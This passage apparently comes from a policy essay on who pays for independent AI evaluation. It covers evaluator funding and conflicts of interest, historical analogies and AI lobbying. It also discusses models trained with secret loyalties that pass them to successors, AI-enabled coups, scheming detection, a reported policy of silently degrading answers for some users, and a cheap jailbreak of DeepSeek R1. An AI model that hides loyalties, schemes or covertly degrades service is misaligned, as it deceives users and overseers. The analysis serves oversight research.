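Donors can fund an evaluator in place of a developer, but they can't give it access to the developer's unreleased models, staff or internal records. An evaluator that refuses payment from developers, as METR does, can therefore still lose that access by criticizing a company.

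Suppose donors give an evaluator $60 million a year because it works inside five frontier developers, and would cut their gifts by a fifth, or $12 million, if one developer expelled it. With the same 50% chance of expulsion, a critical report would cost it $6 million on average, the same as its reputation is worth. If only two developers let it in, losing one would cost it half its income, and it would stay silent. Finding more donors would not change this, because the evaluator can spread the risk of expulsion only across the frontier developers that exist.

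If donors were loyal, and losing access to one of two developers reduced donations by only a tenth, the expected cost of criticism would fall to $3 million, and the evaluator would criticize the developer. METR's donors seem committed. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, enough to run the hypothetical $60 million evaluator for more than a year. METR can also study publicly released models without anyone's permission. Refusing payment from developers therefore makes an evaluator more likely to survive a quarrel with one, though the developer can still stop it from seeing what happens inside the company.

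Expelling an evaluator can also bring a developer unwelcome attention. Amodei publicly promised that Anthropic would admit outsiders whatever its rivals did, so the company could not remove METR unnoticed, whereas one that had made no such promise could end the arrangement quietly.

### What happened when bond issuers paid for ratings

Finance offers a longer record of what happens when the party being judged chooses and pays its judge. Investors used to buy ratings from agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to help them judge whether a borrower would repay. Moody's began charging the borrowers instead around 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's made the change. Moody's ratings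 were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's also charged them, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise occurred among bonds that brought larger fees or had weaker credit quality, as one would expect if the fees were the cause.

The consequences were much worse in the market for securities backed by home loans. A bank assembling a security could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. Securities and Exchange Commission staff who examined the agencies in 2008 found that 12 banks accounted for 80% of a sample of subprime mortgage deals. An agency that annoyed one of these banks could lose a steady stream of fees. In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US investigation, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

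The agencies badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country, which explains part of this failure. But that error alone should have affected large and small issuers alike. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) found that securities from large issuers lost more value than similarly rated ones from small issuers. The gap was concentrated in securities issued between 2004 and 2006, at the height of the boom. The reporting condition implies such a gap when some clients bring in much more business than others.

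A rating agency's fee often depended on the deal going ahead, whereas OpenAI says it never makes an evaluator's payment depend on the result. That difference is encouraging, but an AI evaluator's safety judgment is harder to check than a bond rating. Investors eventually learned which bonds had defaulted, while a model that never causes a catastrophe provides little evidence about whether the evaluator was right to call it safe.

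### Auditors and their biggest clients

Evidence from the auditing of company accounts is more mixed. Linda DeAngelo argued in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) that auditors with more clients have more to lose if they are caught misreporting for any one of them. But the international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when one listed company supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running. An AI evaluator with three clients that paid equally would get a third of its fees from each, more than twice that threshold.

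An audit firm's local office can depend on a client that supplies little of the firm's total income. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of the audit firm's worldwide revenue. But Enron supplied more than a quarter of what Andersen's Houston office earned from auditing public companies, and the staff who approved Enron's accounts worked there.

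A single well-known case doesn't show how auditors usually behave. Reynolds and Francis, in *Does Size Matter?* (2001), studied local offices of the five biggest US firms and found no sign that they were more lenient with clients who were large for the office. If anything, they were stricter. False accounts at a large client bring more lawsuits and attention, and auditors may fear these more than losing the fee.

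*Client Importance, Institutional Improvements, and Audit Quality in China* (Chen, Sun and Wu, 2010) found both patterns. Between 1995 and 2000, individual auditors were less likely to criticize the accounts of clients who mattered more to their business. After reforms in 2001, they no longer favoured those clients. This fits the reporting condition, because the clients were still important but the reforms had given auditors more to lose by staying silent.

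Frontier AI evaluators face less of this pressure, because courts and regulators have only begun to take an interest in them. Brundage and colleagues call for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Without one, AI evaluation is more like Chinese auditing before 2001 than like the US audit offices that Reynolds and Francis studied.

The Enron case is also relevant to Accenture. Even if Anthropic paid Accenture $200 million a year, this would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of around $70 billion. But Faculty, the Accenture AI business that leads the work, could depend on the contract far more than Accenture as a whole does. Accenture also earns money by helping clients use AI systems, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the companies that make them. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business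 with the developers they assess.

### Who funds the AI evaluators

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. All of it came as unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves. Transluce had not done any paid evaluations by early November 2026. Its policy bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

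If Anthropic's employees acted as one client, their 32% would exceed the 20% limit in the earlier example. But they donate as individuals, and Anthropic can't order them to stop. Their shared interest is a subtler problem, because those who hold Anthropic shares lose money when its reputation suffers. In the OpenAI pilot, the funding could bias Transluce towards harshness, since it received five times as much from a competitor's employees as from OpenAI's. The policy requires Transluce to disclose such funding with its results, so readers can judge whether it affected them.

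The percentages count only people who were employees when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic in 2024 with a large shareholding and donated in 2025 would not be counted. Transluce's dependence on wealth from the companies it evaluates may therefore be higher than 38%.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that such connections run through the whole field. Billionaires invest in AI companies and give to charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. For example, one METR board member was previously its chief operating officer and was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were environmental groups funded by oil investors.

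His objection applies to METR even though it turns down money from AI companies and their employees, because a donor can own shares in a company without working there. He thinks full disclosure may well give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment", which is the test he quotes from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments.

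The oil comparison is a fair warning about public trust, but AI donors can disagree with AI companies more than it suggests. Many of the field's funders give because they fear the technology, and an investor with that fear may want evaluators to be tough. Shared beliefs can still narrow what evaluators look for. An organization whose donors and friends all worry about runaway AI may examine sabotage carefully and neglect fraud or discrimination, without anyone asking it to.

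### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, has tried to define independence in a standard called AEF-1. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have all begun to use it. It asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and to confirm that the company they assess does not control them. In the second part of his critique, Bak-Coleman describes five gaps:

- **Past and future jobs.** The checklist asks whether staff work for the developer or its direct competitors at the same time as they evaluate it. It does not ask about recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts interests from the previous 48 months.
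- **Control by a competitor.** The standard rules out control by the developer under evaluation, but not by its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Goodfire would have to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but AEF-1 would not prevent the arrangement.
- **Family and friends.** Shares belonging to a spouse or dependant count as a conflict. An evaluator who gave his shares to his sister could pass the checklist.
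- **Future access.** An evaluator may hold back criticism in order to be invited again.
- **Donors' investments.** Evaluators need not disclose that their donors own stakes in AI companies.

METR's assessment of Anthropic illustrates the first gap. The checklist recorded "no" for simultaneous employment, although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks despite this omission in the standard. The checklist in a different METR report, on risks at several developers including OpenAI, did not include a contributor's recent job at OpenAI.

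These cases establish conflicts of interest, but not Bak-Coleman's stronger claim that the evaluations are "clearly captured". That would require an example of a finding that an evaluator softened or withheld. A longer list of questions would easily close most of the gaps, but not the one concerning future access. Every evaluator that wants to return has that conflict, and disclosing it does not remove it.

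### Criticism that METR published anyway

METR has repeatedly criticized the companies that gave it access. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's report on automated research, METR objected to the small sample and the wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. In October it reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents.

The November review was more serious. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by July 15. Anthropic's public report in August had said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low,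 but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public learned of this understatement because an outsider had read both versions and was free to disclose it.

Neither company dropped METR for its criticism. Three months after the May review, Anthropic gave METR its deepest access yet, and OpenAI announced new work with METR less than a month after the October report. So p in the reporting condition looks lower for METR than the 50% in the example. But METR agreed with Anthropic in both the May and November reviews that the risk of catastrophe was low. It has not yet had to tell a developer that a profitable model is too dangerous to use, which is when the developer would be most tempted to end the arrangement. Companies that would punish criticism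 may also not invite METR, so its experience probably makes developers in general look more tolerant than they are.

The redactions in METR's separate assessment of AI-driven progress at Anthropic are harder to judge. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, explaining that it could accelerate other AI developers. That explanation is believable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help competitors do the same and make Amodei's proposal to slow the industry down harder to carry out. If Anthropic had been protecting its image, it would probably have first redacted the conclusion that it was moving twice as fast, or the criticism of its August report.

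METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether the missing evidence supports the estimate. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another analyst might have interpreted the same records differently, but Anthropic's redactions prevent the public from getting a second opinion.

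## What a dominant company has no reason to pay for

Even if Anthropic had redacted nothing, METR's assessment would have covered only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not how Anthropic treats its competitors, what it asks of Congress or what its executives use its strongest models for. An honest evaluator can still leave a danger unexamined because nobody pays it to investigate or gives it access.

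The companies that can most easily afford evaluators are also the ones whose conduct matters most. They own the most capable models and use them before anyone else, and they have enough money and political access to influence the rules for their own oversight.

### Models that only their maker uses

A developer usually uses a new model for its own programming and research before selling it. Suppose it runs 100,000 copies for four months. By the time the model is released and the public can first read its system card, those copies have done more than 33,000 years of work, some of it on the model's successor. Until the release, only the developer's staff can notice the model's faults, because there are no customers to complain about them.

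An internal model may have access to the developer's code, computers and research results, so it can do damage that a customer's chatbot can't. METR's spring warning about small rogue deployments concerned internal models. Thieves might also steal a model before outsiders know what it can do. Even without a theft or a malfunction, the developer's staff may temporarily have an ability that nobody else can match or defend against, such as finding flaws in other organizations' software.

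Developers have a selfish reason to guard against sabotage and theft, because they would be among the first victims. They have less reason to pay for checks on a model that does exactly what its owner asks, since the owner sees nothing to fix.

Public debate about testing has often focused on released models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has long advocated risk assessments for commercially released models. He now wants legislation that would also require embedded evaluators and limit the speed of progress, to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks this takeover might happen in 2027.

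### What the payer gains from a finding

Companies can gain from some discoveries about themselves and lose from others.

| What the overseer looks for | Example | Effect of a finding on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that hurt customers | An AI agent sends refunds to the wrong people | Keeps customers and avoids compensation |
| Harm to outsiders | Criminals use a voice model to impersonate a pensioner's grandson | Gains little unless victims can sue or public anger reduces sales |
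| Abuse of market power | A developer secretly gives worse answers to customers who are building rival models | Loses an advantage over competitors |
| Hidden lobbying | A developer pays for political adverts through a company with no visible link to it | Loses influence and may face penalties |
| Use of AI to gain influence | Executives ask an unreleased model which legislators they could most easily pressure | Loses influence and may face an investigation |

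Suppose each investigation costs $2 million. Finding the refund fault saves the developer $10 million, so it gains $8 million by paying. The voice fraud costs pensioners $500 million but costs the developer only $1 million in lost sales, so the developer would lose $1 million by paying. The secret restriction on rivals earns the developer $50 million, so paying for an investigation that ended the practice would leave it $52 million worse off, and it would rather spend money to prevent that investigation.

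If the developer doubled in size and these sums doubled too, it would gain $18 million by investigating refunds, break even by investigating the fraud, and lose $102 million by exposing the restriction. Concentration therefore gives a company more reason to look for accidents and less reason to let anyone examine its power. Liability could give the company a reason to investigate the fraud, but it would give less reason to investigate lobbying, which is mostly legal and rarely causes a loss that anyone could prove in court.

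Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade answers when users appeared to be training competing AI systems. Researchers objected to the secrecy, and Anthropic reversed course. An open refusal would also have served developers' legitimate interest in stopping rivals from copying their models. An evaluator who tested the model on ordinary tasks would probably have missed the policy, because it affected only certain users.

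The industry's account of outside assessment concentrates on models. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability, when a safeguard is new and when testing requires specialized or classified knowledge. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic's September offer gave outsiders permanent access to its safety practices. Safety practices don't include lobbying or dealings with competitors. Chatham House noted in 2024 that DeepMind researchers' widely shared list of language-model risks mentioned concentration of power only indirectly.

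Companies sometimes pay for work that brings them little commercial advantage. Apollo Research notes that detecting scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, is not central to developing products or standing out from competitors. OpenAI still invited Apollo to look for it.

Amodei believes a leading company can also make good conduct advantageous. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. He thinks this "Race to the Top" works best when the market leader starts it. It could spread embedded evaluation, which recruits can see and admire, but it is less likely to expose practices they don't know about.

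### A small group that uses AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, concerns the danger that an AI model's owners could use it to stage a coup. Anyone attempting a coup today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters would need far fewer willing people.

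Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could become possible:

- **Open loyalty.** A government or company builds AI systems that obey its leader, even when an order breaks the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If that model helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design that their opponents lack.

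A dominant developer could keep exclusive access to its best model simply by not releasing it. Faster research would make even a short lead more valuable. If AI doubles the speed of progress, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old rate.

The argument requires AI that can replace soldiers and officials as well as programmers, and a lead so large that neither the state nor rival developers could respond in time. A company without an army would probably need allies inside the government, who might expose the plot. These conditions make a coup by a company less likely, but they do little to prevent one by a head of state who already commands an army and buys the company's models.

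To detect such a plot, auditors would have to search models and training data for planted loyalties. They would also need records that executives can't alter, showing who uses the strongest models and for what. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing for secret loyalties, setting clear rules against helping with coups, and giving several independent groups access to powerful capabilities.

A company would gladly pay to have its AI model searched for a hidden loyalty planted by a spy or a disgruntled engineer. But if the loyalty were to the chief executive, that same executive might decide whether to fund the search. Directors could still insist on an audit, and an army could refuse to buy a model without one, though the army would have less bargaining power if only one company sold a model good enough for its needs.

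Tests for deception would not necessarily reveal that a model was helping an executive carry out a plot. The model would be obeying its developer, so an evaluator looking for disobedience might find nothing wrong.

### Losing influence while every system obeys

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without a coup or a disobedient machine. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. These systems have also had to meet many human needs to function, because they depend on human labour and thought, but AI could remove that dependence.

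According to figures Kulveit and colleagues use, consumer spending makes up around 70% of US economic output, and workers' pay had stayed near 60% of it for more than a century. Companies therefore mostly sell to people who earn money by working. If AI takes over the work, people have less money to spend and so less influence over what companies make. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens.

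Suppose an insurer replaces its claims staff with AI that follows instructions perfectly. Its costs fall, so its competitors have to replace their staff too to survive. Although no system has malfunctioned, the industry now has few employees who could refuse an unfair instruction, go on strike or warn a newspaper, and the former staff have less to spend. If this happens in most industries, people may remain comfortable for a time while losing the ability to decide how the economy develops.

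Companies that profit from automation can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which can bring them more wealth. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it is not enough for each AI system to do what its designers intend. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios in which people gradually lose power commonly assume uninterrupted technological progress. But people who lose their jobs can still vote, and they could elect governments that tax AI heavily or restrict its use. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their economic power to weaken that response. Evidence about corporate influence on AI law therefore matters for judging how serious the danger is.

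Overseers would have to measure this danger across a whole society. They would need to know how many decisions companies and public agencies have handed to AI without human review, whether people can still reverse those decisions, and where tax revenue and campaign money come from. Developers have some of the best information about how decisions are being handed over, because they can see what customers use their models for.

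A dominant company might fund part of this work. Anthropic has proposed wage insurance and a larger social safety net to deal with disruption from AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But measuring lost influence benefits the whole population, and even a company with the entire AI market would receive very little of that benefit. The company would also lose sales if a study it paid for concluded that customers should hand fewer decisions to AI.

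### Writing the law on oversight

A company that would lose from oversight can also try to change the law that requires it. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. It would require independent evaluators to assess frontier developers and their models for catastrophic risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) summarizes the terms:

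- Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department.
- Developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results.
- An evaluator that found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours after its assessment to report it.
- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

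Hashim objects mainly that the draft sets no standards for evaluators and lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal institute LawAI expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer and its users, but the draft does not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

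The draft would override state laws on frontier AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic had backed all three, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, although he prefers the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated research.

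In June, Amodei had called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, including the power to block or reverse releases that failed to meet high safety standards. The difference between that proposal and the draft is the strongest evidence that commercial interests shaped the draft.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave the company's reasons for its draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a law that lets states add their own rules. He also said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model. According to Cimino, the draft left child protection, whistleblower laws and ordinary liability to the states, and did not include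 everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators.

The fear of abuse is reasonable. Even Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch". Mowshowitz also takes that risk seriously, but argues that some AI disasters are irreversible, so the government must be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He adds that the evaluator the developer chooses would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Under the draft, choosing a lenient evaluator could therefore weaken the government's case as well as the public report.

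Anthropic faces the opposite accusation too. When the company proposed strict rules in June, Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Amodei acknowledges that its support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture. The two criticisms are compatible, because a law that cost every developer $20 million a year but almost never stopped a release would burden small competitors while barely restraining the leader.

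Other companies have opposed compulsory oversight more directly. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire independent auditors every year. OpenAI, Meta and the investment firm a16z opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the safety of frontier models, while Meta warned that liability would discourage the release of open models. The governor vetoed it. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws if they voluntarily worked with the federal government.

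AI companies and investors have also tried to influence the rules through elections. A super PAC is an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that super PACs backed by OpenAI and a16z wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them. The largest network, Leading the Future, argues that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own political committees, which support state candidates friendly to the AI industry.

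Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) describes OpenAI's role more narrowly, based on an investigation by The Intercept. Much of Leading the Future's money came from an OpenAI executive or investors in the company, so its aims are not necessarily OpenAI's own policy. Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a candidate who had written an AI regulation bill in New York. Bores lost, although Public First, which favours regulation and had received $20 million from Anthropic, spent some of the money supporting him.

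### Whether outside attention fills the gap

Large companies attract reporters, lawsuits and investors' questions that small ones escape, and this scrutiny may partly replace the oversight they won't fund. For example, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that within four days of the leak, the company had promised to revise its draft. A start-up that circulated the same text would probably have attracted little notice. Critics also forced Anthropic to reverse its hidden restriction on users who were training rival models, and subscribers sued four developers within a week of their September statements about slowing down.

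Voters also limited the industry's influence. Crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million on the 2026 elections, but most of their money in competitive races backed losers (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Most Republicans supported by AI super PACs lost (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). By late October the committees were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

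A company can influence lawmakers without winning most elections. A legislator who saw millions of dollars spent against Bores might decide not to write a similar bill. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Reporters discovered the arrangement, but voters have a harder time judging spending that is less visible.

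Heavy scrutiny can miss serious misconduct even at large companies. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of fraud at large listed US companies normally comes to light. The estimate is based on the extra scrutiny Arthur Andersen's clients received after its collapse forced them to find new auditors. Large listed US companies publish audited accounts every year, whereas the rules for reporting on internal AI use are much newer.

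Investors have little reason to expose conduct that raises profits, and courts need a law and a plaintiff with evidence to act. A large company can also influence what courts can do. Anthropic's draft, for example, would have narrowed state courts' power to suspend a dangerous model.

These cases don't show how often small developers escape notice, so they can't establish how much extra scrutiny size brings. They do suggest that this scrutiny works best on conduct that leaves a public trace, such as a bill or an advertisement, and internal use of unreleased models leaves much less of one. Anthropic's risk reports and model cards run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Unless embedded evaluators have permission to study how executives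 use the models, the public may learn about that use only if an employee is willing to report it.

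## Who pays when models are open and suppliers are many

Evaluators don't need the developer's permission to test an open-weight model, and they can't lose access by criticizing the developer. Anyone with suitable computers can download the model, test it at low cost and publish the results. But the developer may earn little from a model it gives away, and nobody can monitor what strangers do with their copies.

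### From the developer to the user

GLM-5.3, made by the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), shows how control over an open model passes from one party to the next. Z.ai announced the model on August 14, 2026, but considered it so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company held back the weights for two weeks of testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, and Z.ai could still have cancelled the release.

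Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added software to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's computers, so they protect only the service that Z.ai hosts. The effects of the training are in the weights, so every copy of the model has them, but a user can remove them with further training.

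Z.ai released the weights after the two weeks under an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and resell the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Most people get such models from a hosting site, usually Hugging Face. The site can scan files for malicious code and delete a model that breaks its rules. It can count downloads, but it can't see how people use the models, and deleting the original file doesn't remove existing copies. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody shared the weights publicly within about a week.

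Other companies then adapt the model, for example by training it further on insurance claims, or run it for customers who have no suitable computers. A company that runs the model can inspect customers' requests and ban those who misuse the model. A customer who dislikes this can download the weights and run them privately, where no outsider can monitor their use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once a developer releases weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

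| Party | Main reason to want oversight | What it can check after release | How someone could charge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reputation and sales of its hosted service | The published weights and its own service | A fee on revenue or on training |
| Hosting site | Trust in the site | Files and download counts | A fee for each model or download |
| Company that adapts or runs the model | Paying customers and possible lawsuits | Its own version and its customers' requests | A fee on sales |
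| Business with a private copy | Avoiding errors in its own work | Its own use | A higher price for computers or support |
| Criminal with a private copy | None | Its own use | Hardly at all |

A fee on downloads would be easy to avoid, because one paid download can supply any number of free copies. A fee on the companies that run models for others would be easier to collect, but would push some customers towards running their own copies. Any compulsory levy would also have to cover developers abroad.

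A developer that releases its model's weights also learns less about how the model is used. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reviewed open models in 2024, and its *Competition, Innovation, and Research* notes that developers of open models generally lack the feedback and usage logs that closed developers have. If a fraud gang uses a private copy, Z.ai may never learn of it. Even if Z.ai fixes the fault in its next version, the gang can keep using the old one.

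### Why every user may wait for another

Suppose fifty companies run the same free model, and a $3 million assessment by six specialists would prevent $20 million of losses, spread equally among them. Each company would gain $400,000, so none would pay for the assessment alone. A closed developer that received 40% of the same benefit would gain $8 million, so it would pay for the assessment itself.

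The developer of an open model may not fund the missing oversight. It pays for testing before release, while other companies sell services based on its model and keep much of the income. It also has less to fear from lawsuits. If somebody alters the model and uses it to impersonate a pensioner's grandson, the pensioner must first find that person, and the developer can blame the alteration.

### When openness lowers the cost enough

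A company pays alone when its share of the benefit, F × V, exceeds the cost C. Openness reduces both sides. Let f be the fraction of the original share that the largest beneficiary still has after release, and k the fraction of the original cost that remains. Somebody will pay alone if

fF × V > kC.

In the example, the largest share falls from 40% to 2%, so f = 0.05. The largest beneficiary now gains $400,000 from the test and will pay for it if it costs less than that. If openness cuts the cost from $3 million to $300,000 (k = 0.1), the test goes ahead, but the largest beneficiary gets back $1.33 for each dollar it spends, compared with $2.67 for the closed developer. Openness raises this return only if k is smaller than f, which here means the test must cost less than $150,000.

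Openness can also reduce V. A fault found in a closed model is repaired for every customer, but users of published weights get a warning, which some will ignore. If this halved the value of the assessment, each company would gain only $200,000 from it, so nobody would pay even $300,000.

Real tests can be far cheaper than that. In January 2025, researchers from the network company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 testing R1, an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with 50 harmful prompts, and got past its safeguards every time. A human expert would need about 20 hours to break into "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network. At advertised prices, the computing for one attempt costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 (the predecessor of GLM-5.3), $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6.

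These prices leave out the cost of the experts who built the network, which is usually larger. Attackers can try an open model on a real network for the same price.

Whether a model gets tested depends at least as much on who has permission to test it as on how much testing costs. Suppose a thousand research groups could afford to test a model, and each independently has a 1% chance of caring enough to do it. The chance that at least one tests it is above 99.99%. If a closed developer admits only ten of these groups, the chance falls to about 10%.

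Openness mainly reduces the cost of testing the finished weights. It helps much less with searching the training data for a planted loyalty, because developers rarely publish that data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Monitoring every private copy is impossible with any budget. Openness is therefore likely to bring more testing of popular models and less detection of misuse.

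### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use, provides a longer record of who pays for a shared good of this kind. OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts traffic for much of the web. In early 2014 its foundation was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. The foundation earned more from contract work, but always less than $1 million a year. Only one developer worked on the library full time.

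In April of that year, engineers at Google and at the Finnish security company Codenomicon independently found the flaw now called Heartbleed. A computer connected to a server could send a short message, state its length and ask for it back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. About half a million trusted websites were vulnerable.

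The code, including the flaw, had been public for more than two years. Free access had made it easier to check, but apparently nobody had checked that part carefully enough. Steve Marquess, who managed the foundation's money, thought OpenSSL needed at least half a dozen full-time developers. At an assumed $200,000 a year each, six would have cost $2.4 million over two years. The magazine *eWEEK* put the clean-up cost at $500 million or more. If the six had a one-in-ten chance of catching the flaw, a company that bore about 5% of that cost would have gained, on average, by hiring them all. Perhaps no company bore that much, and none could have known in 2012 what the flaw would cost.

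In the week or so after the disclosure, some 200 people gave OpenSSL about $9,000. Later that month the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, started the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and IBM, each promised it $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in all. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code, and supported other projects.

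OpenSSL had millions of users, but its substantial funding came from thirteen large ones. They resembled Olson's intermediate group, which is small enough for each member to notice whether the others pay. Concentration among the users of a free good can therefore produce funding even if its suppliers are volunteers. However, the companies acted only after the damage was done, and the sums were small for companies of their size, since Google earned $100,000 in about a minute.

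The money improved OpenSSL but didn't prevent similar trouble elsewhere. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba reported a severe, eight-year-old flaw in Log4j, a volunteer-maintained library for recording what programs do. In May 2022, six companies pledged $30 million towards a two-year, $150 million plan to secure open-source software.

An attack on the compression library xz was more deliberate. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping its overworked volunteer maintainer, won his trust and planted a backdoor in early 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on his computer took half a second too long and traced the delay to xz. He could read the code without permission, and he found the backdoor about five weeks after its first release. Companies could have made the attack harder by paying the maintainer or giving him trusted help, but xz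 was one of thousands of small libraries, and few companies knew they depended on it.

### Project Glasswing and the shortage of repairs

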